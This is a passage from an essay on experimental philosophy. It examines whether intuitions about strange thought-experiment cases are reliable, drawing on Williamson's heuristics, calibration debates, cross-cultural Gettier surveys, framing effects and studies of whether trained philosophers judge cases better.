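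People using the suppositional heuristic judge a sentence of the form "If A, C" by supposing A and then judging C. In another of Williamson's examples, Mary has a ticket in a million-pound lottery. Supposing that it wins, people conclude that she gets a lot of money, so they accept "If Mary's ticket wins, she will get lots of money." On the same supposition the ticket can't lose, so they reject "If Mary's ticket wins, it will lose." They don't know what she would spend the money on, so they have no opinion about whether she will buy a house if she wins. The heuristic lets people use what they know about a situation before they are in it. For example, someone can tell that a vase will smash if John drops it, even with no idea how likely he is to drop it.

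Yet the suppositional heuristic gives inconsistent answers even about the roll of an ordinary die. Six is one of the three even numbers on a die, so on the supposition that the number is even, the probability of a six is 1/3. The heuristic therefore gives the sentence "If the number is even, it is a six" a probability of 1/3.

But we can also get there in two stages. Suppose first that the number is a six. If we also suppose that it is even, it is still certainly a six, so the sentence has a probability of 1. Now suppose instead that the number isn't a six. If we also suppose that it is even, it certainly isn't a six, so the sentence has a probability of 0. The chance of a six is 1/6, which makes the overall probability

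(1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 0) = 1/6.

The same sentence now has two probabilities, 1/3 and 1/6. This is a version of an argument by David Lewis. Williamson uses the general result to show that the heuristic can be consistent only if there are never three or more possible outcomes.

Williamson has a second proof that doesn't involve probabilities. In simplified form, we accept that Mary's ticket will lose and then suppose that it wins. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including that she gets the money and that she doesn't. Anyone who applies the heuristic strictly must then both accept and reject "If Mary's ticket wins, she will get lots of money."

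Two papers dispute this. *Suppositional Attitudes and the Reliability of Heuristics for Assessing Conditionals* (2022) argues that the inconsistency comes from Williamson's assumptions about what it is to reject something under a supposition, and that it disappears on another natural understanding of such rejection. *Williamson on conditionals and testimony* argues that Williamson overestimates the reach of heuristics. The persistence heuristic raises a separate issue that matters more for puzzles about survival.

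These heuristics fail on ordinary things like dice and sand because someone uses them in an unusual way, by repeating a step thousands of times or making one supposition on top of another. People rarely do this in conversation. Williamson points out, for example, that they seldom deny a whole sentence like "If he drops the vase, it will break." They say instead that if he drops it, it *won't* break, and this habit hides most of the problems with the heuristics. A philosopher can therefore take a heuristic outside its normal range without telling a strange story. Strange stories make this easier, since readers often have to combine suppositions that people don't normally combine.

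Williamson doesn't conclude that people should distrust their judgment in general. Camouflage works because we judge the shapes of things partly by where their colours change, but our sight is still generally reliable. Williamson wants philosophers to treat verdicts about cases as data that contain some errors, because a theory that fits all of them will fit the errors too.

### A judge who is right 97 percent of the time

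The smell test also shows how a rule that works very well in daily life can fail completely on a particular set of cases. Let A be the feature a judge goes by, here whether the food smells bad. Let B be the feature that settles the truth, here whether the food would make someone ill. Suppose that A and B agree in 970 of 1,000 everyday cases. These figures are invented, and the argument doesn't depend on their exact values. A judge who goes by smell is then right 97 percent of the time and wrong in the other 30 cases.

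Now suppose someone serves only food from the other 30 cases, such as chicken that smells fine but would make you ill and cheese that stinks but is harmless. The same judge, using the same rule just as carefully, would be wrong about all of it.

When philosophers want a case that separates two rival theories, they look for one where features that usually occur together don't. A person's excellent record of everyday judgment comes almost entirely from cases where those features did occur together, so it isn't much of a guide to how well they will judge the philosophers' case.

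It is also hard to tell from the record which feature the judge is following. If we checked 20 everyday cases at random, A and B would have about a 54 percent chance of agreeing in all of them, so a judge who followed the wrong feature would get a perfect score more often than not. If we checked 100, the chance of a perfect score would be below 5 percent, but we would need some way of finding out the true answer each time. With food, someone eventually gets ill, and the judge may then notice the mistakes and stop relying on smell. The example assumes that this hasn't happened.

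The example also assumes that the truth follows B. If it followed A, the judge would be right about everything on the table. The judge's reliability there could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, depending on which feature matters, and the 97 percent from daily life does little to narrow that range.

### Checking intuitions against known answers

In *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, Cummins (1998) argued that philosophers can't check their intuitions against cases where the answer is already known, as we can with a telescope. When Galileo reported seeing mountains on the moon through his telescope, his opponents asked whether the telescope was producing them. Cummins thought the proper response was to point it at something of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced.

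*The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (Irikefe 2024) sets out Cummins's requirements for such a test. The known answers can't come from intuition, since that is what we are testing, or from another source that still needs checking, such as the intuitions of experts. They also can't be answers that everyone already agrees on, because then the test would be pointless. That seems to leave only a fully worked-out theory of the subject, and anyone who had one could use it to answer the questions directly. Cummins concludes that intuition "can be calibrated only when it is not needed."

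Irikefe replies that by this standard nobody could have their eyesight tested. An eye specialist asks a patient to read a chart and compares the answers with what is printed there. But the specialist knows what is printed there by looking, and anyone who tested the specialist's eyes relied on sight too. Cummins's own example has the same problem, because people needed their unaided senses to know the size and shape of whatever Galileo pointed the telescope at. If we accept that eye tests and telescope tests are informative, we can't reject a test of intuition just because it relies partly on intuition.

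Jonathan Weinberg and his colleagues make a more modest demand, which Irikefe thinks is the right one. They say we have reason to trust an instrument on new things if we can calibrate it using some known answers and an account of how it works. Galileo needed both because, as Machery notes, people could check the telescope against towers on earth but not against craters on the moon, and opponents such as Martin Horky exploited this. Weinberg and his colleagues think philosophers are in a similar position. They have plenty of easy everyday judgments to check intuition against, but no account of how it works that would justify trusting it about philosophical cases.

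Irikefe thinks intuitions about many philosophical cases can be trusted because people judge them with the same abilities they use every day to tell what others know or whether someone was cruel. He limits this to cases with "mundane realism", meaning that they could easily happen with the world as it is. Holding a winning lottery ticket counts, even at odds of several million to one, because only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently. The stopped clock and Paul Jones ringing the wrong hospital also count. Teletransporters and people who divide don't, because biology and physics would have to work differently. Irikefe compares readers of mundane cases to ordinary chess players, who can follow a move they have never seen because the board and the pieces are the same as always.

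So even this defence of intuition doesn't cover the teletransporter. Its restriction to mundane cases is slightly odd, though, since the seven-legged visitor isn't mundane either but is easy to judge. The chess comparison suggests that a better restriction would depend only on whether the features of a case that bear on the question still work as they usually do.

Irikefe's evidence that people judge mundane cases reliably is also weaker than a check against known answers. Much of it consists of surveys in which people from many countries give the same verdict. This is good evidence that the verdict doesn't come from one culture. But Williamson's heuristics may be nearly universal, and if one of them misled everybody, people would still agree, but on a wrong verdict.

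### Does everyday judgment fail the same test?

Everyday judgments about knowledge and about right and wrong don't get much clear feedback either. Nothing obvious happens to a person who wrongly thinks it was fine to read a friend's letters. If judgments deserve trust only when outcomes have corrected them, the argument seems to cast doubt on many things people are sure of in ordinary life.

In *Does the Method of Cases Rest on a Mistake?*, Mizrahi answers a similar objection by comparing thought experiments to visual illusions. He says that his argument counts only against judgments made in bad conditions, just as people who distrust their eyes about the Müller-Lyer lines can go on trusting them about everything else. This is the right kind of answer, but it needs an account of bad conditions that excludes everyday life. Mizrahi says the trouble is that readers fill in missing details in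 different ways. In the story of the violinist, a reader who could manage nine months in bed might judge differently from one who couldn't. But people fill in missing details in almost every story they hear, including the one about Mary in London. We can also measure the Müller-Lyer lines to show that they are an illusion, whereas Mizrahi has no equivalent way to show that readers of a thought experiment are wrong.

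Another answer is that everyday judgments get more feedback than they seem to. Irikefe discusses the philosopher Avner Baz, who says that our ordinary use of words like "know" is open to "the feedback of reality". If I tell you that a colleague knows about a meeting, you may rely on her to turn up, and if she doesn't, you may complain to me. In a philosophy seminar, the only negative feedback I can get is disagreement from other philosophers.

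Irikefe objects that having something at stake can make people worse judges. In one survey, researchers showed almost 700 American adults photographs of two presidential inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Donald Trump's crowd was plainly smaller than Barack Obama's, but 15 percent of Trump voters said it was larger, compared with 3 percent of non-voters. This is a fair warning that people can ignore feedback. But anyone could still check the photographs and see that the 15 percent were wrong, whereas no observation would settle whether Parfit's traveller survives.

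Irikefe also argues that judgments about philosophical cases are connected to everyday ones. In a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues, people who were more willing to push the man off the bridge were also more lenient about things like padded expense accounts. The correlation was 0.25, so answers to one question accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in answers to the other. Even a much stronger correlation would show only that people bring the same attitudes to both questions, and those attitudes could be mistaken in both.

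Everyday judgments about knowledge get feedback, but it is rough. The woman who reads the right time from a stopped clock will catch her train whether or not she knows the time, so an observer who thinks she knows it won't find out that afternoon that they were wrong. But the observer would probably also expect her to be right if she looked at the clock again an hour later, and she would be wrong.

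Moral judgments get less feedback. Blame and gratitude are feedback of a sort, but they express other people's moral judgments, which may contain the same mistakes. A slave owner whose neighbours all approved would have taken their approval as confirmation, much as the physician on the typhoid ward did with his results. So learning from outcomes can't be the only reason everyday moral judgments deserve trust.

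The argument about exotic cases doesn't require a test for every everyday judgment, the requirement that led Cummins into trouble over eyesight. Everyday and exotic cases also differ in a way that doesn't depend on feedback. In the 970 everyday cases where A and B agree, a judge who follows either feature gives the same answer. That answer is right whether the truth follows A or B, so nobody needs to have found out which one it follows.

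Suppose a man promises to visit his sick mother, then stays home to watch television. He has broken his word, hurt her and acted selfishly. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes an act wrong, but he probably did something wrong on any of their theories, so we can be fairly confident about him without settling the disagreement. We lose that advantage when someone invents a case designed to have some of these features without the others.

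This protection wouldn't help if the truth depended on something nobody had ever paid attention to, although that possibility alone isn't a reason to doubt any particular judgment. A more practical problem is that features that usually occur together sometimes occur separately in ordinary life too. Questions about abortion, eating meat and lying to spare someone's feelings are hard partly because there are familiar considerations on both sides. The argument is therefore a reason to give less weight to people's first reactions to some everyday questions. It is a weaker reason here than in the teletransporter case, because a person who lies to a friend may later find out how the friend felt about it.

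## Whether judgments become less stable as cases get stranger

Researchers can test whether people's answers stay the same when something irrelevant changes, even if nobody can check whether Parfit's traveller survives. If strangeness undermines judgment, such changes should affect answers more as cases get stranger. Readers with no practice judging similar cases should be more easily swayed by the wording of a story, the story they read before it, or the opinions common where they grew up.

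Almost everyone would blame the man who watches television instead of visiting his sick mother, whatever they had just read. Answers about the traveller should shift more easily. Presentation effects are changes in judgment caused by the wording or order of cases rather than their relevant content. Experimenters have looked for these effects and for differences between cultures, mostly by surveying people with no training in philosophy.

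### Why agreement isn't proof

Stich and Tobia point out in *Intuition and Its Critics* that if people judge differently whether a character knows something depending on which other story they read first, some of their answers are false. The reading order doesn't affect what the character knows. They add that disagreement among people from the same culture who read the same page raises the same problem, although some of it may come from inattention or misunderstanding.

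Disagreement therefore limits how reliable people's judgments can be. If a question has one right answer, and 60 percent of people say yes while 40 percent say no, at most 60 percent are right. Wider agreement raises that maximum but doesn't guarantee that most people are right. If 95 percent say yes and the rest say no, the share who are right could be 95 percent or only 5 percent.

Agreement is still evidence of reliability, because accurate judges will agree and people who are guessing usually won't. But people who aren't guessing could also agree because they share a mistake, such as one of Williamson's heuristics might cause. Hawke and Schoonen argue that when people agree about a case made of ordinary parts, we should assume they are right unless we have a specific reason to suspect an illusion, because everyday judgment about such things is generally accurate. That seems fair for ordinary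 cases but less convincing for exotic ones, where the dispute is about whether the accuracy of everyday judgment carries over at all. So stable answers are weaker evidence of reliability about the teletransporter than about a phone call to a hospital, while unstable answers are evidence against reliability in both cases.

### The hospital and the stopped clock

In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues reported that most students with Western backgrounds said that the person in a Gettier case lacked knowledge, while most students with East Asian or South Asian backgrounds said that the person knew. But each of the two Asian groups had only 23 students, and later researchers couldn't reproduce the difference.

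*Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 521 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, each questioned in their own language. One of the stories was about Paul Jones, who rings the wrong hospital about his wife. The researchers first asked whether Paul knows that his wife is in hospital. Later they asked people to choose between saying that he knows it and saying that he feels like he knows it but doesn't actually know. The second question matters because people sometimes use "know" to mean "feel sure", as when a football fan whose team lost says she just knew it would win.

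On the second question, between 65 and 95 percent of people denied that the character knew, depending on the country and the story, and the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. On the plain question, most of the Indian participants, who spoke Bengali, said that Paul knew. Machery and colleagues suspect this is because the usual Bengali word for knowing doesn't always distinguish it from believing. An apparent difference in judgment between cultures can therefore be a difference in vocabulary. The researchers analysed only the 245 people who thought the character's belief was justified in every story. This was reasonable, since a Gettier case needs a justified belief, but it excluded more than half the sample.

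*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, a larger survey by Machery, Stich and colleagues, used only the story about Paul. It collected answers from 2,838 people in 23 countries and 17 languages, and kept 2,230 of them. According to Hawke and Schoonen, between 70 and 90 percent denied knowledge in every country, apart from a very small group of Israeli Bedouins. The plain question again produced more variation. The odds that someone would deny knowledge were more than three times as high in Britain or Brazil as in France. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking, which includes the bat-and-ball puzzle, were also more likely to deny knowledge.

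Other Gettier cases give less uniform results. *Registered Replication Report* (2024) describes a survey of 4,724 people in 19 regions, who read three stories. It followed up an experiment by John Turri and colleagues, in which people were about as willing to credit someone with knowledge in a Gettier case involving counterfeits as in a matching case without the luck. In the larger survey, people were 1.86 times more likely to credit someone with knowledge when luck wasn't involved. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, compared two kinds of Gettier case and found that the difference between them varied somewhat between the two countries.

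People's judgments can depend more on the details of the story than on their country. In *Gettier Was Framed!*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2018) gave 298 Americans either the story about Paul or one about a woman who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. When people could choose "feels like she knows", 85 percent denied that Paul knew, but only 63 percent denied that the woman did. When asked only whether the person knew, 76 percent denied it for Paul and 35 percent for the woman.

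Machery and colleagues call this a framing effect. Both characters have formed a true belief from misleading evidence, and the researchers think the other differences between the stories don't affect whether the characters know. Hawke and Schoonen are less sure. Hospital staff are usually right about who their patients are, so Paul was unlucky to be misled, whereas the woman was lucky that a stopped clock, which is useless for telling the time, was right. If that difference matters, people weren't necessarily being inconsistent. But if neither character knows, as most philosophers think, many people still misjudged the clock case.

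Machery and colleagues suggest an explanation close to the argument about strangeness. Paul's story resembles being misled by what someone says, which people have practice judging, while the clock story doesn't resemble anything they often judge. The researchers also offer other explanations, such as that people may notice Paul's false belief that his wife is at University Hospital more readily than the woman's false belief that the clock is working. They call the two cases "equally unusual", although stopped clocks are surely more common than hospital patients who share a missing wife's name. So if practice explains the gap, it has to be practice in judging such situations, as Weinberg's measure of unusualness suggests.

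Order had a smaller effect. Some people read a Gettier story after one about a shopper who has good reason to think a fake diamond is real. Across the two Gettier stories, 69 percent of them denied that the Gettier character had knowledge, compared with 79 percent of those who read the Gettier story first. The difference was barely statistically significant. In another experiment, first reading about a man who plainly knows that a table is red had no detectable effect.

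### How big does an effect have to be?

Machery's criterion for unreliability, which Hawke and Schoonen quote from *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, requires that a demographic or presentation variable influence people's judgments about a case and that the influence be large enough. Psychologists often call a gap of more than 30 percentage points large, but Machery doesn't think this settles whether the influence is large enough. For example, if everyone in one half of a population says yes and 70 percent of the other half does too, the gap is 30 points, but 85 percent of people agree. If the figures are 52 and 48 percent, the gap is only 4 points, but the population as a whole does no better than chance.

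Machery therefore counts judgments about a case as unreliable if some irrelevant variable affects them and the answers, averaged over that variable, are close to an even split. The table applies this test to the two experiments in which Machery and colleagues compared the hospital and clock stories directly. The averages give each story equal weight.

| Experiment and question | Deny knowledge, hospital | Deny knowledge, clock | Gap in points | Average |
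|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, plain question | 76% | 35% | 41 | 56% |
| First, "feels like" question | 85% | 63% | 22 | 74% |
| Second, plain question | 74% | 43% | 31 | 59% |
| Second, "feels like" question | 80% | 69% | 11 | 75% |

Hawke and Schoonen say that 74 percent is substantial agreement, and that it should make us slightly less confident in the usual verdict, not lead us to reject it. But the plain question gives averages much closer to an even split, so the same two stories can pass or fail Machery's test depending on how researchers ask about them. Hawke and Schoonen reasonably prefer the "feels like" question because it separates knowing from feeling sure. However, it also reminds people that someone can feel they know something without knowing it, which may encourage them to deny knowledge.

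Machery and colleagues reply that even small effects matter because they "add up". They had also surveyed 350 people in four countries, who read the hospital story first and the clock story after the one about the fake diamond. On the "feels like" question, 89 percent denied knowledge in the hospital story and 52 percent in the clock story. That gap is big, but it compares the most favourable combination of story and order with the least favourable. Machery's criterion concerns the average, so small effects would make a judgment unreliable in his sense only if they lowered the average, and these two figures still average about 71 percent.

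### The man who always knows the temperature

The hospital and the clock are both fairly ordinary, so we can't learn much about exotic cases from them. Keith Lehrer's Truetemp case is a better test. In one version, a falling rock hits Charles on the head and rewires his brain so that he is always right about the temperature. He has no idea this happened. One day he believes it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. According to reliabilism, a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a sufficiently reliable process, so Charles knows the temperature, but Lehrer thought he obviously doesn't.

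Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, reported that what people read beforehand affects whether they think Charles, who has a thermometer in his head but doesn't know it, knows the temperature. Some participants first read about a chemist who has learned from a scientific journal that mixing two cleaning products makes a poisonous gas. Others first read about a man who has a "special feeling" about a coin toss and happens to be right. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant strongly agreeing that Charles knows the temperature, the average was 2.4 after the chemist, 3.2 after the coin toss and 2.8 when Charles came first. If these results were solid, they would fit well with the prediction that judgments become less stable as cases get stranger, because people have very little practice judging cases like Charles's.

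These findings don't seem solid. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) describes three attempts to reproduce the effect, one in Polish and two in English. None succeeded, although the article calls these failures "not decisive". In a later experiment with more than 1,600 people, the three averages were all between 3.4 and 3.7. One yes-or-no version did produce a clear effect: 57 percent of people who read about the coin toss first said that Charles knows, compared with 39 percent of those who read only about Charles. A similar experiment with different wording found no clear effect.

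Judgments about an exotic case may depend more on its wording than on the order of presentation, which apparently has a fairly small effect. The story in that last experiment has a surgeon implant a tiny thermometer in Charles's head and explicitly describes the process as reliable. Of the people who read only this version, 61 percent said that Charles knows the temperature. That is 22 points more than for the version with the rock, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

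### Are philosophical intuitions surprisingly stable?

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Joshua Knobe (2021) concluded that two decades of experiments had mostly not revealed the widespread instability he had expected. For example, early studies in which researchers seated participants at filthy desks or played them the sound of someone vomiting had suggested that disgust makes moral judgments harsher. An analysis of 51 such studies, with 5,102 participants, found a small effect overall, and it disappeared after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

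Knobe also describes a study in which Toni Adleberg and colleagues asked men and women about fourteen philosophical cases. Their answers differed on only one, about whether someone might be a brain in a vat. That case is strange, but so is Twin Earth, an imaginary planet much like ours where the stuff people call "water" is a different substance, and the study found no such difference there. If strangeness generally made men and women diverge, we would expect them to diverge over Twin Earth too.

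Knobe doesn't claim that stable intuitions are true. In a large international study, people read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. When asked whether anyone there could have free will, 47 percent said yes and 53 percent said no, and the split was about the same in every region. If there is a right answer, about half the people in each region got it wrong. So if strange cases confuse everyone equally, comparing cultures would be a poor way to detect the effects of strangeness, and it would be better to look at how evenly people divide.

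Knobe also treats framing effects as inconsistency, not instability. He calls intuitions unstable when the same question gets different answers from different groups or in different surroundings. People are inconsistent if they answer two differently worded questions in ways that can't both be right, even if everyone does the same. So someone can accept his whole review and still think the gap between the hospital and the clock is a serious problem. The prediction about strangeness covers both kinds of variation.

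*Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery, 2021) was a reply to an article in which Knobe cited 30 studies. Stich and Machery accused him of cherry-picking and listed 100 studies that did report differences, by culture, age, gender, personality and other traits. These 100 studies had more than 40 million participants in total, or about 93,000 without the three largest. Stich and Machery added that the failed replications Knobe cited all concerned studies from just two provocative papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published an attempt to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that supported him.

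The longer list shows that Knobe's first selection was one-sided, but not that such differences are common, because Stich and Machery included only studies that reported a difference. They also left out effect sizes, and a study with thousands of participants can detect a difference too small to matter. In his reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe argues that even the studies on their list reveal surprising similarity.

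Both sides can be right about the same data. Researchers have often asked people whom a name refers to when the speaker is badly misinformed about its bearer. Suppose all that John has heard about Gödel is that he proved a famous theorem, but Gödel actually stole the proof from someone else. When John says "Gödel", is he talking about the thief or the real discoverer? Pooling studies of this and similar stories, Knobe found that 56 percent of answers from Western participants and 45 percent from Asian participants fit the theory on which John is talking about the thief. The two groups differ, but people within each group disagree with one another much more.

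### When the choice seems real

All of these surveys ask about hypothetical cases, so the answers affect no one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared a hypothetical choice with one that participants believed was real. Participants saw five mice in one cage and a single mouse in another. They were told that the five were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Of these participants, 84 percent pressed the button. When the researchers described the same situation to other people, only 66 percent said they would press it. Participants' answers to stories about sacrificing one human life to save several also failed to predict what they did with the mice.

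This is a good reason not to treat answers to thought experiments as forecasts of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about whether the answers are true, because people might press the button while thinking it wrong, or think it right but lose their nerve. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of strangeness. The imagined cages were no stranger than the real ones, and the stories about human lives, though further from everyday experience, also differed from the choice about the mice in who would suffer and how badly.

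### Testing strangeness directly

Ranking the cases by strangeness can't show whether strangeness reduces agreement, because the cases also differ in subject, length and wording. Most people in most countries agree about Paul and the hospital, while they divide almost evenly over free will in a universe where everything is determined, which fits the prediction. But people also divide over the stopped clock when they are asked the plain question, even though a stopped clock isn't very strange.

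None of the experiments described here varies how strange a case is while holding the question fixed, so they test the central prediction only indirectly. A direct test is hard to design because making a case stranger usually changes the facts that its answer depends on, and may change the right answer too. A difference between people's verdicts on the ordinary and strange versions would therefore show little about the effect of strangeness.

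Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing how easily the verdicts change. Suppose one group reads about a woman who loses half her memories in an accident, and another reads about a woman whose memories are half replaced with Greta Garbo's by a scientist. Both groups say whether she is still the same person. Beforehand, half of each group reads a story in which someone plainly survives, and the other half reads one in which someone plainly dies. If strangeness undermines judgment, these earlier stories should influence answers about the scientist more than answers about the accident. A third group could read about the same accident happening on Mars. That sounds stranger but changes nothing relevant to the question, so the answers should be about as stable as they are for the accident on Earth.

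## Whether trained philosophers judge strange cases better

The people who judged Paul's phone call, the stopped clock and Charles's thermometer mostly had no training in philosophy. Some philosophers think this makes the results much less worrying. Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise* repeats a comparison from Kirk Ludwig. Most people have poor intuitions about infinite sets, but nobody treats that as a reason to distrust mathematicians. If training improves philosophers' judgment in a similar way, surveys of the public are little evidence of how reliable philosophers are. If this argument, known as the expertise defense, works for exotic cases, training can make up for the lack of experience with them.

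The comparison with mathematicians has a weak point, though, because mathematicians can check their intuitions against proofs. When a proof contradicts something that seemed obvious about infinity, they give up what seemed obvious, and over the years their intuitions come to fit what they can prove. The expertise defense needs something in philosophy that corrects intuitions as proofs do in mathematics.

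### What training could improve

Timothy Williamson, probably the best-known advocate of the defense, doesn't think philosophers develop a special faculty for seeing truths. Buckwalter (2016), in *Intuition Fail*, quotes him as saying that a philosophical education improves "far more mundane skills", such as noticing the details of a story and whether they matter. Williamson argues that philosophy is a fairly normal academic discipline and that thought experiments are one of its typical tasks, so we should presume that people trained in philosophy are better at them until someone produces evidence that they aren't. In *Replies to Ichikawa, Martin and Weinberg* (2009), he adds that a discipline can't suspend its methods until experiments have vindicated them, because interpreting experiments also requires methods. If everyone waited, all inquiry would stop.

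Being good at thought experiments takes several abilities, and philosophical training may improve only some of them.

In one version of Parfit's story, the scanner leaves the original traveller alive. A careful reader notices that there are now two people, one on Earth and one on Mars, so they can't both be the one person who pressed the button. Someone who knows the literature also distinguishes being exactly alike from being the same person, since even two new coins that are exactly alike are still two coins. Both abilities prevent mistakes. A beginner who says the copy must be the traveller because nobody could tell them apart has probably confused the two ideas, and a teacher can point that out.

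Even careful readers who draw all the right distinctions disagree about whether the traveller survives in the simpler version, where the scanner destroys the original. Reaching the right verdict takes an ability beyond drawing distinctions, and it is the one philosophers need if they are to use such verdicts as evidence.

In *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*, De Cruz describes philosophers as expert elicitors of intuitions. On this account, many intuitions come from spontaneous ways of thinking that develop early in life, though practice also contributes, and philosophers are skilled at drawing them out during an argument. This is a real skill, but drawing out an intuition doesn't show that it is true.

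### What a philosopher can learn from

Weinberg, Gonnerman, Buckner and Alexander (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, compare philosophy with fields in which psychologists have studied expertise. They warn that people are generally not very good at judging who will develop expertise and in what circumstances, so years of study don't establish that philosophers judge cases better. They find no good reason to think that better organized concepts, mastery of established theories, or practical skill at handling hypothetical situations, which training might provide, protect philosophers from the mistakes other people make in surveys. Mastering a theory might make someone's verdicts more consistent, for instance, but not more accurate if the theory is wrong.

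Their main doubt, according to Buckwalter, is about feedback. A doctor who misreads an x-ray may later learn of her mistake, and she can check her reading against other tests. Philosophers seldom have either advantage when they judge what counts as knowledge or justice. Research on other fields suggests that feedback matters. According to Bach's *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, experts generally beat novices at chess, weather forecasting and judging livestock, where trainees get direct feedback, but not at clinical psychiatry or financial advice, where they don't. Bach nevertheless denies that this research counts against philosophers.

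Williamson is also more optimistic. He estimates, in a passage quoted in Mizrahi's *Three Arguments against the Expertise Defense*, that training with thought experiments has "about two and a half of the three characteristics" that help to produce genuine expertise: repeated practice with fast and accurate feedback, breaking a task into smaller ones, and using external aids. Philosophers break arguments into numbered premises and use formal logic as an aid, but how much feedback they get depends on what they are trying to learn.

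A student who overlooks a sentence in a story may hear about it within seconds, and she can reread the story to see that her critic is right. This kind of feedback builds skill, and she can get it about Parfit's traveller as easily as about a stopped clock. But if she has read the story correctly and says that the traveller dies, her colleagues can tell her that they disagree, or that her verdict conflicts with a theory she accepts.

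Disagreement from colleagues can help a philosophy student train her intuitions only if the colleagues are more likely than she is to be right. Philosophers disagree with one another about whether a traveller survives being rebuilt from new matter. In a 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 36 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and about 31 percent the view that the traveller dies. The rest gave other answers. If there is a right answer, at most about 54 percent of those who took a side were right. Some of them were probably following a theory rather than an intuition, so the figure doesn't measure intuitions alone, but answers this divided give a student little to train on.

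A contradiction is better feedback because it guarantees that something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. People who reach one when thinking about the Combined Spectrum are like students who are told they made mistakes on an exam but not which answers were wrong.

### Philosophers under test

Rini describes a 2012 experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman recruited people over the internet and grouped them by whether they had an advanced degree in philosophy, an advanced degree in another field, or no advanced degree. The researchers also looked separately at people with a doctorate in philosophy who specialized in ethics.

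Everyone judged a series of stories, including variations on the runaway train. In some stories, a person diverts the train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. In others, the person pushes someone into its path. People usually think pushing is worse. But participants in every group, including the ethicists, were more likely to rate the two acts as equivalent if they read a pushing story first.

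The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that causing a death as a means of saving others is worse than causing one as a side effect of saving them. About two-thirds of the philosophers who had read the switch story before the pushing story endorsed the principle, compared with fewer than a third of those who had read the stories in the opposite order. The order had no such effect on non-philosophers' views of the principle.

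This is the most worrying result for the expertise defense, because training seems to have made the problem worse. The philosophers apparently saw how the stories bore on the principle, but then fitted the principle to verdicts that depended partly on the order of the stories. The result also gives us a reason not to count consistency with theory as good feedback. If a philosopher's theory changes along with her verdict, the two will agree whatever the verdict is, and she may take the agreement as confirmation.

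Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tested whether greater familiarity or more careful thought would help. Philosophers were still affected at least as much as other academics. Those who already knew the puzzles did no better, and neither did those who claimed expertise on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Making people wait and think about other ways of describing the case didn't help either.

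Some other findings about philosophers look less solid. In 2011, Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich questioned philosophers at a conference. One of their stories was about Jim, who can save a group of prisoners from execution only by killing one of them himself. Philosophers' answers differed by about 25 percentage points depending on whether the person who had to act was the reader or someone else. Students' answers also differed, but in the opposite direction. Mizrahi also cites an experiment in which spraying the questionnaire with Lysol, a disinfectant, changed how philosophers and students rated moral stories, though again the effect differed between the two groups. Studies of disgust and moral judgment have held up poorly, so this result should be given little weight.

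In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann describe a large online experiment with moral philosophers and lay people. They chose five well-known effects from research on decisions and built a moral story around each. In one, Carl is standing on a pier when he sees a shark heading for five swimmers. He can draw it away from them by making loud noises, but it would then kill a fisherman swimming between him and the shark. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others rated the same claim with an ending that mentioned the fisherman's death instead. Everyone had already read about both outcomes, so the ending added no information.

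Over the five stories combined, wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger among lay people, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Wording affected philosophers most in a well-known problem about choosing between programmes to fight a disease, where the same outcomes are described either as lives saved or as deaths. The wording of the story about Carl clearly affected only lay people. Horvath and Wiegmann consider this a real advantage for the philosophers, but Wiegmann acknowledges that the result for lay people would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several stories. The experiment found no sign in either group of the difference between acting and observing that Tobia and colleagues had reported.

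Philosophers did better in an earlier study by the same two researchers, which asked specialists in the theory of knowledge about several cases. Only about 4 percent of the specialists agreed that a little girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 34 percent of lay people. This may be because specialists are quicker to distinguish knowing something from feeling sure of it. But the specialists also tended to say that people know things in cases modelled on a famous story in which a man called Henry looks at a real barn, unaware that most of the apparent barns in the area are painted fronts. According to the standard literature, philosophers broadly agree that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn. So a student who learns the profession's official view may not even be learning what its members find intuitive.

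These studies compare people who are already trained with people who aren't, so they can't show whether training caused the differences. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One’s Intuitions?* reports a study that followed philosophy undergraduates and other students for three and a half years. Witold Hensel and the other researchers say their data don't fit well with the idea that training develops skills for judging cases, and are at best compatible with the weakest of three versions of that idea.

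None of these experiments tests philosophers on anything as exotic as teletransportation. The shark and runaway train cases are unusual, and they separate the number of lives saved from the way someone saves them. But people know what rescuing someone or causing a death involves, and philosophers have discussed such trade-offs for decades. If training doesn't steady their judgment in these cases, we have some reason to doubt that it does in less familiar ones, though this is an inference.

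### Were the tests fair?

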